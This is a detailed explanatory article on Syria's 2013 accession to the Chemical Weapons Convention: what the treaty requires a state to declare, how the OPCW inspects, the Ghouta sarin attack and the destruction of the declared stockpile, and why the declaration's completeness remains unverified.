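# Syria's chemical weapons declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

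## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks a state to declare, and who checks it

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a 1993 treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, during its civil war, and sent the OPCW a formal declaration of the weapons, materials and sites it had.

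Inspectors then spent more than a decade checking that declaration. As of 24 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, and none of the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 remained. Yet the OPCW still did not accept the declaration as accurate and complete, and that same month its inspectors had found dozens of chemical munitions that Syria had never declared. Inspectors can verify the destruction of declared items while undeclared weapons remain, because under the Convention the state writes its own declaration and most inspections go to the places listed in it.

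### What counts as a chemical weapon

The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers much more than shells and bombs full of poison gas. Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, includes three things, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their ingredients, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose; munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing such chemicals; and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. An empty bomb casing built to carry gas is therefore a chemical weapon in its own right, and a state can't avoid the definition by storing the parts in different places.

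A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or do them permanent harm through its action on life processes. That takes in a great many ordinary substances, so the holder's purpose has to do most of the sorting. The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
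- military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

A toxic chemical is a weapon if a state holds it for any purpose the Convention does not permit, whether or not it appears on any list. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory can explain a few grams of a nerve agent as research material, but it would have a hard time explaining tonnes.

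Three terms recur in the Syrian case. Sarin is a nerve agent that blocks an enzyme the nervous system depends on, and high doses cause seizures and paralysis. Mustard agent is an oily liquid that blisters skin and burns the eyes and airways, and it injures far more people than it kills. A precursor is a chemical ingredient used at any stage of making a toxic chemical.

The treaty also has three lists, called Schedules, of chemicals that need routine monitoring. According to the annex on chemicals in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no civilian use, including sarin and mustard agent. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen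 cyanide.

Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three schedules. Waterworks use it to disinfect water and manufacturers use it to make plastics, but it is also a choking agent, which makes the lungs fill with fluid. A state does not have to declare a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks as a weapon, but it must if an army sets the same cylinder aside to drop on a town. The OPCW's Executive Council applied this rule, the general purpose criterion, to Syria in July 2020, when it asked the government to declare any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention".

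This makes chlorine much harder to verify than sarin. A hidden tank of sarin is nearly enough evidence on its own, since hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own one. With chlorine, an inspector needs evidence of what the owner meant to do with it, such as where it was, who controlled it, and whether someone had fitted the cylinder with fins or a fuse.

### What a new member must declare, and when

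The Convention takes effect for a new member on the 30th day after it deposits its papers, and the state then has another 30 days to submit its initial declaration. *Article III*, in the OPCW's text, sets out the contents:

- **Weapons.** Whether the state has any, or has any on territory it controls; their precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory; any transfers to or from other countries since 1 January 1946; and a general plan for destroying them.
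- **Production facilities.** Every one the state has, or has had at any time since 1946, with plans for closure and destruction, and any transfers of production equipment.
- **Other facilities.** Laboratories, test ranges and other sites that have served mainly to develop chemical weapons since 1946.
- **Riot control agents.** The name and structure of each chemical the state keeps for that use.

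A state may leave out of its declaration only weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985.

The inventory must be very specific. Under the rules on stockpiles in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW's *A. Declarations* reproduces, a state gives the name and coordinates of each store and a site diagram that marks the individual bunkers. It gives the total weight of each chemical, and the type, calibre, number and weight of fill of its munitions. It also lists empty munitions and the chemical it intended to put in them. Inspectors can compare what they count with these figures. Because the declaration reaches back to 1946, it also gives a history of the programme, which may contain contradictions.

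The Convention defines "production facility" narrowly. The term covers equipment for filling weapons and for the last stage of making Schedule 1 chemicals, or other chemicals that have weapons uses and almost no permitted ones. It would include a workshop where soldiers load chlorine into bombs, but not an ordinary chlorine plant.

Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, a state that has submitted its declaration must immediately open its declared weapons to inspectors and may not move them except to destroy them. Article V similarly requires the state to stop all work at production facilities immediately, except what is needed to close them, and to close them within 90 days. The treaty entered into force in 1997 and gave its members ten years to finish destruction. A state that joins after that period, as Syria did, must destroy everything "as soon as possible", in an order that the Executive Council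 sets. The state also pays for the destruction, and for the OPCW's verification of it unless the Council decides otherwise. It must make separate declarations about its civilian chemical industry, first an initial one and then one every year.

A state may need to amend its initial declaration. It may find forgotten shells in an old depot, for example, and Article IV obliges it to report, secure and destroy whatever it discovers later. An amendment alone does not show whether the state has just discovered what it is adding or knew about it all along. The duty to declare also continues after a change of government. The OPCW holds that Syria's obligations remain valid after the transfer of power in December 2024, so the new authorities inherited the old government's unfinished declaration.

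### Who declares, who verifies and who decides

The state declares, and responsibility for getting the declaration right stays with the state. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, verify what it submits. Its head, the Director-General, felt the need to repeat this in a letter to Council members in November 2025, recalling that the Convention keeps the role of a state with weapons to declare apart from the role of the Secretariat. (Sabrina Dallafior now holds the post, as Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports for Syria's state news agency.)

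The Secretariat's staff may not take instructions from any government and have no power to punish one. When they have doubts about a state's compliance that they cannot resolve by consulting it, the OPCW text requires them to inform the Executive Council.

The Council consists of 41 member states, which the full membership elects for two-year terms. It can ask a state to correct a problem by a deadline. Decisions of substance need the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28. The Conference of the States Parties ranks above the Council and gives every member one vote. If its members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can make a decision. If a state ignores a request from the Council, the Conference can suspend that state's rights and privileges under the treaty. In grave cases, it can recommend collective measures or take the matter to the UN General Assembly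 and the Security Council. The treaty does not allow it to expel a member.

So inspectors establish what is wrong with a declaration, and governments vote on what to do about it.

### Routine visits, challenge inspections and investigations of use

A fact sheet on the American Chemical Society's website divides OPCW inspections into routine inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. They differ in who initiates them and where the inspectors may go.

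Routine inspections take place at declared sites. Soon after a state declares its weapons, inspectors visit the stores, check the identity and quantity of the chemicals, count the munitions and fix seals so that they can tell if anyone removes stock. They have unimpeded access to every part of a declared store, choose which items to examine, and can tag munitions for sampling. They give 48 hours' notice of later visits, whose timing the state should not be able to predict. When destruction begins, inspectors monitor it in person and with instruments. They also visit civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. With these powers, it would be difficult to hide much from them inside a declared store. According to the OPCW text, the first stockpile inspections are meant to confirm "the accuracy of the relevant declarations".

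Any member state may demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, "declared or undeclared" in the words of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope.

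The procedure is slower than "short notice" suggests, though. The timetable in the OPCW text runs like this:

1. The Director-General tells the state which site is at issue at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of arrival, the state must bring the team to the edge of the site. The two sides may then go on arguing about where the boundary runs.
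4. Within 108 hours of arrival, the team must get inside.

With the minimum notice, a state can take up to five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. For up to the first 24 hours, nobody has to log the traffic. After that, inspectors can check departing vehicles, but people and private cars may leave without a search. Inside the site, the state can negotiate what the team sees. It may cover equipment, remove papers and limit the analysis of samples to chemicals on the Schedules and their breakdown products, which would exclude chlorine. It must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has shielded has no part in a breach, and it may not use these protections to conceal one. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to an extension.

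No member requested a challenge inspection of Syria, although *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argued that the United States and its allies should have done so in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

When a member state requests an investigation of an alleged chemical attack, a team goes wherever the evidence is, including hospitals and refugee camps. It collects soil, munition fragments and blood samples, and interviews victims, witnesses and medical staff. Its final report is due within 30 days of its return and must include anything it learned that might identify where the weapons came from. The investigation can also provide evidence about a state's declaration. If a state uses sarin after inspectors have accounted for everything it declared, it must have kept some back or made more, even if nobody has found the stockpile.

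### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect, if the items it lists are not as described, or incomplete, if it omits anything it should list.

A state with eleven stores of chemical weapons might declare only ten. Inspectors could visit all ten, count the shells, take samples, fix seals and eventually watch the contents go into the destruction plant, and find that every figure matched. The declaration would be correct but incomplete, and inspecting the ten declared stores, however often, would not reveal the eleventh.

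If the declaration lists 200 shells at one of the ten stores but inspectors count only 180, the declaration is incorrect. It may also be incomplete, because the 20 missing shells could be at an undeclared store. A state that hides an eleventh store therefore has to keep its records for the other ten consistent with its false declaration.

Routine inspections check whether what a state has declared is correct. Inspecting an undeclared store over the state's objection requires a challenge inspection, which the Secretariat cannot start on its own authority. Another member state must request it and specify the location, with coordinates if possible, so someone must already have a good idea where the store is. Without a challenge inspection, the Secretariat can question the state, compare its answers with the documents, and report any discrepancies.

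The OPCW assesses whether Syria's declaration is "accurate and complete". The count of 27 production facilities came from Syria's own list, so verifying that all 27 had been destroyed did not establish whether Syria had ever had others.

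## Syria's accession in 2013 and its first declaration

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, refused to acknowledge that his army had chemical weapons until September 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian leader discloses locations of dozens of chemical weapons sites* (2013). He acknowledged them after a sarin attack on the outskirts of Damascus in August led the United States to threaten air strikes. By the end of October, his government had given the OPCW a declaration of about 700 pages.

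### The Ghouta attack and the threat of strikes

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an area of Damascus suburbs where the opposition held territory. President Obama said the attack killed more than 1,000 people. US and European officials later told Entous and Bendavid of *The Wall Street Journal* that about 1,400 had died.

A UN team had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate older allegations from other parts of the country, and the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, sent it to Ghouta instead. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so the team worked under powers that the UN General Assembly had given the Secretary-General in 1987.

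The inspectors worked during a ceasefire of five hours a day. They spent only two hours in the suburb of Moadamiyah, on a day when a sniper fired on their convoy, and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma. They measured and photographed the rockets, took 30 samples from in and around the impact sites, and interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers. Their doctors examined 36 survivors. Most of the environmental samples contained sarin or chemicals associated with it, and blood and urine tests confirmed exposure in almost all the survivors the inspectors assessed. The air had been cooling before dawn, which would have kept the gas close to the ground and let it sink into the lower floors where people were sheltering.

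The team's report, which the United Nations (2013) published on 16 September, found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. It did not identify who fired them. In the White House's *Background briefing senior administration officials Syria* (2013), American officials had already expressed "high confidence" that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia blamed the rebels, and its officials dismissed the UN report, according to Arms Control Today's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* (2013).

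On 31 August Obama argued publicly for limited strikes and sought a vote in Congress to authorise them. On 9 September Syria's foreign minister accepted a Russian proposal to hand over the weapons for supervised destruction. The next day Obama said he had asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

Syria deposited its papers of accession on 14 September and promised to apply the Convention provisionally at once. Without that promise, the treaty would not have bound Syria until 14 October, and under the ordinary timetable its declaration would have been due on 13 November.

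### The framework of 14 September

On the day Syria acceded, the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, announced a plan for eliminating its chemical weapons. Their teams had worked it out in Geneva in two and a half days, without Syria. "We weren't negotiating with the Syrians," an American official said in the US State Department's *Background Briefing in Geneva* (2013).

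The Russian and American ambassadors to the UN circulated the text in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives* (Churkin and Power, 2013). It gave Syria one week to list its chemicals, munitions and facilities. By November, OPCW inspectors were to finish their first visits to the declared sites, and Syria was to destroy its production and filling equipment. Everything else was to be eliminated by the middle of 2014. The Americans described these dates as targets and thought they could be met. According to the Americans, the Russians were a little less willing to say so.

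The United States and Russia agreed that Syria had about 1,000 metric tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, including sulfur mustard and sarin, but they did not agree on where the material was. The Americans believed that at least 45 sites had some connection with the programme and that nearly half of those had held usable quantities of chemicals. However, they did not go through a map with the Russians, and they knew that Syria had been moving material.

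### What the Executive Council required

The OPCW's Executive Council turned the plan into obligations on 27 September, in a decision numbered EC-M-33/DEC.1. The full text is in Ban's *Letter dated 27 September 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). These were the deadlines:

| Date | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | Secretariat | Begin inspections in Syria |
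| 4 October 2013 | Syria | Give the name and quantity of every chemical, the type and number of munitions, and the coordinates of all storage, production and research facilities |
| 27 October 2013 | Syria | Submit the formal initial declaration |
| 27 October 2013 | Secretariat | Inspect every facility on Syria's list |
| 1 November 2013 | Syria | Destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment |
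| 15 November 2013 | Executive Council | Set detailed destruction requirements and interim milestones |
| First half of 2014 | Syria | Eliminate all chemical weapons material and equipment |

The Secretariat had five days to pass Syria's submissions to all member states, under the OPCW's confidentiality rules. Foreign governments could therefore compare the declaration with their own intelligence, but the public could not read it. The Director-General had to report to the Council every month. If he reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider taking the matter to the UN Security Council. Other clauses allowed the Secretariat to rehire former inspectors on short contracts, required Syria to appoint a senior official as its contact point, and asked member states for money.

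The terms on access went well beyond the Convention's. Syria had to give OPCW personnel an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites", without another member having to request a challenge inspection. The decision also required the Secretariat to inspect, as soon as possible, any further site that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter first. It did not include the Convention's step-by-step timetable for challenge inspections.

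Inspectors hardly used these powers. Because they depended on the Syrian government for their safety, it had "an effective veto over inspectors' movements", according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in The Times of Israel's *Assad did not give up entire chemical weapons arsenal* (2015). One inspector told the *Journal* that the team could not risk antagonising its hosts, because it might lose access everywhere. The United States and other powers could have named additional sites but never did, according to The Tower's summary of the *Journal*'s investigation, because they did not want a standoff. The legal right to go anywhere therefore did little to test whether Syria's list was complete.

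The Council made the decision because of the "extraordinary character" of the Syrian case and recorded that it set no precedent, so another state joining the Convention with a hidden stockpile would start from the ordinary rules.

### What the Security Council threatened

A few hours later, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2118 (2013)*, which ordered Syria to comply with every part of the OPCW decision. Because UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, this bound Syria under the UN Charter as well as the Convention. The resolution also required Syria to give inspectors access to places and to anyone whom the OPCW had grounds to consider important to its work.

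In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, the Security Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which covers economic sanctions and military force, if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. The paragraph did not specify a measure, so the Council would have had to pass another resolution to impose sanctions or authorise force. That would have required at least nine votes in favour and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

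Kerry and Lavrov described the same paragraph very differently on the night of the vote. Kerry told members that if Syria did not comply, "the Council will impose measures" (UN Security Council, *7038th meeting*, 2013). Lavrov said the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic use of coercion. He said any response would have to be proportionate to violations that were "100 per cent proved". Lavrov described the procedure more accurately, and it meant that Russia, Syria's closest ally on the Council, could block any penalty.

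### What Syria declared

Syria submitted a first disclosure on 19 September 2013, by the OPCW's dating, added to it on 4 October, and filed its formal initial declaration on 23 October, four days before the deadline. OPCW experts helped the Syrians prepare the declaration. Their help made it more likely to contain the right information in the right form, but they had to rely on what the Syrians told them about the programme.

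The OPCW's first monthly report gives the main figures:

- **Category 1:** about 1,000 tonnes. This category covers chemical weapons made from Schedule 1 chemicals, and in Syria it consisted largely of ingredients for binary weapons, whose makers keep two components apart and mix them shortly before use.
- **Category 2:** about 290 tonnes of other chemicals.
- **Category 3:** about 1,230 unfilled munitions.
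- **Facilities:** 41 facilities at 23 sites. There were 18 production facilities (including fixed filling plants), 12 storage facilities, eight mobile filling units and three other facilities related to the programme.

Syria also reported finding two cylinders that it said were not its own and that probably contained chemical weapons. *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Arms Control Association, 2014) later put the declared chemicals at 1,308 tonnes.

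By 22 October inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 facilities, and their findings matched the information Syria had given. By the end of the month they had reached 21 of the 23 sites; fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit.

Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher, noted in The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* (2013) that Syria had declared nearly 1,300 tonnes, while public estimates had stayed at around 1,000 since the mid-1990s. He understood that most or all of the 290 tonnes in Category 2 was isopropanol, a common industrial alcohol that appears on none of the Convention's Schedules but reacts with a Schedule 1 chemical to make sarin. An army that stores sarin in binary form needs a great deal of isopropanol, and under the general purpose criterion all of that alcohol counts as a chemical weapon.

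Without the isopropanol, the declared total was about 1,000 tonnes, which matched the outside estimates. Those estimates may have excluded isopropanol. Zanders was not satisfied with that explanation because he thought the estimates had always implicitly included precursors, and he considered the extra quantity significant. The published estimates were too vague to settle the question. French intelligence had listed several hundred tonnes of sarin, several tens of tonnes of VX (another nerve agent) and several hundred tonnes of mustard agent, without breaking these amounts down by ingredient.

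Zanders also wrote that the negotiators could not have been surprised, because Syria had given them details of its inventory during the Geneva talks. This is hard to reconcile with the American briefing on 14 September, where officials gave a figure of 1,000 tonnes and denied negotiating with Syria. But the OPCW had Syria's first disclosure by the time the Executive Council set its deadlines on 27 September.

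### Forty-five sites, or 23?

Some early doubt about the declaration came from an apparent gap in the number of sites. American officials spoke of 45 while Syria had listed 23, and press reports such as Defense One's *How Many Chemical Weapons Sites Does Syria Have?* (2013) raised the possibility that there were more.

Part of the gap came from how sites and facilities were counted. A site is a location that can contain several facilities. Zanders had learned that Syria had clusters of installations outside Damascus and Homs. He concluded that the American figure of 45 and the Syrian figure of 23 did not necessarily conflict, since Syria's 23 sites contained 41 facilities. The first disclosure had listed 43 facilities, but Syria had counted one production facility twice, and one storage facility turned out to be empty, so it did not belong in the declaration.

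The number of production facilities also depends on what one includes. The OPCW's October report refers to 26, which is the 18 fixed facilities plus the eight mobile filling units. Its recent reports give 27, after later amendments to the declaration.

Even so, Syria's 41 declared facilities correspond less closely to the 45 sites on the American list than they appear to. Eight of the 41 were mobile, so only 33 had a fixed location that could match a listed site. American officials also thought that nearly half of their 45 sites had held usable chemicals, whereas Syria declared 12 storage facilities. Syria could have consolidated its stocks before declaring them, as the Americans said. Determining whether it did so or left some sites out would have required comparing the two lists site by site, and neither list was public.

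### Why agreement with intelligence estimates proved little

The September disclosure pleasantly surprised Western officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that it was a serious document and roughly matched American estimates. One cautioned that "we don't know what we don't know".

Syria could see outside estimates of its stockpile before it declared anything, so the agreement between its declaration and those estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. France published its figures at the start of September, and the United States gave its own to reporters on 14 September, five days before Syria's first disclosure. According to a *New York Times* article preserved by News Sniffer, Russia had accepted the American figure after a briefing by American intelligence experts, which suggested that Syria would eventually declare a similar amount. The article treated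 that as encouraging, but a government that wanted to keep a reserve would also have had good reason to declare about 1,000 tonnes, since a much lower figure would have exposed it immediately.

The match between Syria's declaration and foreign intelligence estimates ruled out crude concealment, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small hidden reserve. If Syria had declared 300 tonnes, the United States could have called the declaration false within days. Twenty tonnes of hidden nerve agent, however, would be about 2 per cent of the expected total, far too little to detect using an estimate like "several hundred tonnes". The estimates also could not account for anything that foreign intelligence had missed. An honest declaration would therefore have looked much the same as a carefully dishonest one, though this does not show that Syria adjusted its declaration to fit the estimates.

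The rockets at Ghouta allowed a stricter check of Syria's declaration. Syria had to list its chemical munitions by type, and UN inspectors had measured the rockets, so the list could be compared with physical evidence that Syria did not control. Officials told Entous and Bendavid that the Syrian government never had to account for the types of short-range rocket that UN investigators believed were used there.

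Some officials publicly expressed doubts in 2013. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, said that Syria had apparently evacuated older sites that were by then in rebel territory, and asked what might remain there (*Racing the Clock, Chemical Experts Begin to Disarm Syria*, The Nation, 2013). In November, an American official told Reuters of "indications" that Syria might intend to hold back part of its stockpile (*US official*, The Jerusalem Post, 2013).

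### Speed or a full accounting first

The negotiators chose to remove and destroy what Syria declared as fast as possible, and to leave most of the checking of whether the declaration was complete until later. American officials in Geneva said their top priorities were rapid international control of the weapons and a very aggressive timetable for eliminating them.

There were good reasons for this. A city had been attacked with sarin a few weeks earlier, and the chemicals were in a country at war, where they might be used again or captured. Disarmament could also be useful without a complete list. Inspectors could watch the Syrians burn the alcohol for binary sarin, cut up empty munitions and wreck mixing equipment, which is technically much simpler than destroying nerve agent. Each of those steps made another attack harder, even if Syria was hiding something else. Syria's cooperation was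 also fragile. American officials later argued to *The Wall Street Journal* that demands for more access and fuller disclosure might have ended it.

One argument for requiring a full accounting before removing the stockpile is that Assad had given way when American strikes seemed close, and that threat was likely to fade once removal was under way and Washington had a success to protect. Another is that while the stockpile is still in place, inspectors can compare the chemicals and containers with production records and what the people who ran the programme remember. After destruction, they have to rely much more on documents and whatever samples they took.

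In *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, a review later commissioned by the OPCW, the disarmament consultant Ralf Trapp (2015) found that much of the information inspectors needed at the start was "lacking, incomplete, or uncertain". He saw a risk that the focus on rapid removal would push verification below its normal standard. For example, inspectors only screened a random selection of the declared chemicals with portable instruments before loading, and laboratory analysis to confirm what the chemicals were waited until they had left Syria. Trapp was still confident that none of the declared material had gone missing.

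The negotiators still formally sought a complete declaration. When asked in Geneva what would happen if Syria's declaration was evasive, an American official replied that this "may well be seen as an event of noncompliance". The matter would then have returned to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

Requiring a full accounting of Syria's chemical weapons before destruction began would probably have been a mistake. The OPCW had still not accepted the declaration as complete in May 2026, so waiting for one could have left 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in Syria for the whole war. But the inspectors could have tested the declaration while destruction went on, and the Council's decision did not prevent this. The obstacles were a shortage of people and the need to keep the Syrians cooperative. The first OPCW team in Damascus had 19 members, some of whom were helping the Syrians write the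 declaration. The Secretariat then concentrated on removing the chemicals and did not resume systematic work on the declaration until April 2014. Trapp acknowledged the argument that this work should have begun at the outset, but he judged that other tasks had to take priority in the circumstances.

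## Destroying the declared stockpile, and what was certified

Syria had to destroy its chemical weapons programme itself. Ban Ki-moon explained in the *Letter dated 28 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2013) that neither the OPCW nor the UN had a mandate to do the work. On 16 October 2013 the two organisations set up a Joint Mission, led by Sigrid Kaag, to verify the destruction and provide security and logistics. The mission closed at the end of September 2014, and the OPCW continued without it.

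Inspectors could closely track the chemicals they had seen in October 2013 from the Syrian stores to the incinerators abroad, but they had much less evidence about anything Syria had moved, emptied or destroyed before they arrived.

### Equipment and empty munitions

The first job was to stop Syria from making or loading more chemical weapons. Syrian workers made the production, mixing and filling equipment unusable, which the OPCW calls "functional destruction", and inspectors oversaw the work at the sites they could reach. By 22 October the workers had disabled critical equipment at 20 of the 26 production facilities. According to Trapp, they finished by the 1 November deadline.

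Most of the buildings at Syria's declared production facilities were still standing in November, when the Lebanese news site Naharnet reported that Syria had finished destroying the facilities. Their destruction took years longer. Naharnet also reported that all the chemicals and precursors were under seal.

Fighting had kept inspectors away from two of the 23 declared sites. In November they checked one of them remotely. Syrian personnel took sealed cameras with GPS to the site and filmed what the inspectors told them to, and the inspectors then confirmed where and when the footage was shot. It showed a battle-damaged building, long abandoned, as Syria had declared. The OPCW had not yet visited the other site. It reported that Syria described the site as inactive and had moved its contents elsewhere, where inspectors compared them with the declaration. The comparison confirmed the listed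 items, but the inspectors had only Syria's word that nothing else remained at the site.

On 18 November Syria told the OPCW that it had destroyed all its declared unfilled munitions. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of just over 60 per cent of them, and they confirmed the rest by the end of December. On 21 November Syria amended its declaration, raising the number of munitions from about 1,230 to about 1,260. The amendment also gave details of the chemicals and equipment the programme had received between 1982 and 2010.

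The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. Syria had destroyed only 12 munitions by 22 October, and no chemicals had left the country, so the prize is not evidence that the disarmament was complete.

### From the stores to the port

In its declaration, Syria proposed that other countries destroy most of its chemicals, and the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, agreed that this was the most workable option. The Executive Council set the terms on 15 November in the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria would keep legal ownership of the chemicals until they were destroyed, and states that carried or destroyed them would not take on the legal duties of a country with chemical weapons. Syria would destroy the isopropanol, the alcohol for its binary sarin, on its own territory.

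The Syrians packed the chemicals at 12 storage sites and drove them to the port of Latakia, with equipment from Russia, the United States and China. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships then took them out of the country. The OPCW planned several checks to make sure that nothing disappeared on the way:

- Inspectors would oversee the repacking, in person or with remote monitoring equipment.
- They would weigh the chemicals or establish the quantities by other means.
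- They would take samples from containers chosen at random.
- They would seal each shipping container and fit it with a tracking device.

Inspectors screened some of the chemicals at Latakia with portable instruments, and fuller analysis followed abroad. Trapp found that the records from the first inspections, road movements, ports and destruction plants together gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any material. The later checks were strong evidence because Syria no longer controlled the chemicals and could not, for example, swap the contents of a tank already in Finland.

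But this accounting began with the stock that inspectors found in October 2013. The declaration also listed containers that had held mustard agent, and the Council required Syria to destroy the residue in them. Inspectors could check that the containers were clean, but they needed documents or witnesses to establish what had happened to the mustard. They faced the same problem with weapons that Syria said it had destroyed or converted before they arrived.

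### Missed deadlines

The first chemicals reached Latakia on 7 January 2014, a week after Syria's deadline for removing the most dangerous ones. Only two more shipments, both limited, had arrived by 10 February. Syria then proposed to finish the removal at the end of May. OPCW planners thought it could be done by 31 March, and Syria responded by proposing 13 April.

By late March about 49 per cent of the chemicals due for removal had left. After a pause that Trapp attributes to the security situation, shipments resumed on 4 April, and by 25 April 92 per cent had left. Most of the rest was at one storage site that the Syrian authorities said they could not reach. The twentieth and last movement to Latakia was on 22 and 23 June, and the Danish ship *Ark Futura* took the final load aboard.

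| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production equipment | 1 November 2013 | Finished on time |
| Remove mustard agent and the main binary ingredients | 31 December 2013 | Last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy unfilled munitions | 31 January 2014 | Inspectors verified the last of them by the end of December 2013 |
| Remove other chemicals, except isopropanol | 5 February 2014 | Last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
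| Destroy isopropanol in Syria | 1 March 2014 | 93 per cent gone by late March, the rest by June |
| Destroy production facilities | 15 March 2014 for the last group | One aircraft hangar still out of reach in October 2015 |
| Destroy mustard agent and the main binary ingredients abroad | 31 March 2014 | Mustard agent and the main sarin ingredient destroyed by 18 August 2014 |
| Destroy all other chemicals abroad | 30 June 2014 | OPCW announced completion in January 2016 |

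An AFP report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV blamed the delays on both foot-dragging by Assad's government and the civil war. The speed of the April shipments suggests that packing and trucks were not the main constraint during the winter, but it does not show whether the government was stalling or the roads were too dangerous. When the last load left, Üzümcü acknowledged the delays but judged that Syria's cooperation had been adequate.

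### Neutralisation at sea and incineration on land

On 2 July the *Ark Futura* reached the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, where crews transferred its most dangerous cargo to the US ship *Cape Ray*. This cargo was sulfur mustard and methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), the main ingredient of Syria's binary sarin. Inspectors watched the transfer, which took less than 48 hours.

The *Cape Ray* carried a portable hydrolysis plant, which broke chemicals down by reacting them with water. The ship carried out this work in international waters in the Mediterranean from 9 July to 18 August, with an OPCW team on board throughout. It neutralised almost 600 tonnes of mustard agent and DF, according to the OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2015). That was a little under half of the 1,328 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared by then. The OPCW kept samples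 from the ship and the other destruction plants in its laboratory for future reference.

Neutralisation left about 5,800 tonnes of liquid waste, nearly ten times the weight of the original chemicals. A German government plant disposed of 335.5 tonnes from the mustard agent, and the Finnish company Ekokem handled 5,463 tonnes from the DF. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission announced that Ekokem and the American branch of the waste company Veolia had won commercial contracts, chosen from 14 bids. Both companies also destroyed other declared chemicals. Britain arranged for two plants on its territory to take some of the stockpile, including two ingredients for binary weapons.

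By late August 2014, about 93 per cent of the declared chemicals had been destroyed, including the isopropanol in Syria. The rest took another 16 months, largely because of hydrogen fluoride, which is highly corrosive. In June 2015, 16 tonnes of it were still at Veolia's plant in Port Arthur, Texas. Some of the cylinders had corroded so badly that Veolia needed a new way to process them safely, and it had to destroy 75 cylinders to finish the job.

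Syria told the Council that it could not afford destruction abroad, so other countries paid. By September 2015 the OPCW's trust fund for destroying the weapons had received just over €50 million. Thirty member states and the European Union contributed to this fund or to a smaller one for verification. The full cost was higher, because the trust fund excluded help in kind, such as the *Cape Ray*, the cargo ships, the naval escorts and the German and British treatment plants. China, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom supplied escort vessels.

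In June 2014, OPCW experts inspected the two cylinders that Syria said were not its own. Samples showed that the cylinders contained sarin, but did not establish who had filled them. Inspectors verified their destruction in May 2015 and recorded them as abandoned weapons, outside Syria's stockpile.

### Hangars and tunnels

Syria had destroyed 14 of its 26 production facilities by mid-July 2014. Work had not begun on the other 12, which were seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures. Officials from Syria, Russia and the United States had been discussing since January how to destroy them. The Council approved a plan on 24 July, four months after the deadline for destruction.

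The UN's project office hired two Syrian companies that the government had chosen. Its arrangement with the OPCW was worth up to €25 million and also covered support for the inspectors. Work on the tunnels began in December 2014, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all five by July 2015. The OPCW installed remote monitoring equipment at four of the tunnels to detect any attempt to reopen them. The companies used explosives and heavy machinery on the hangars. Six of the seven had been destroyed by October 2015, but fighting still prevented access to the last.

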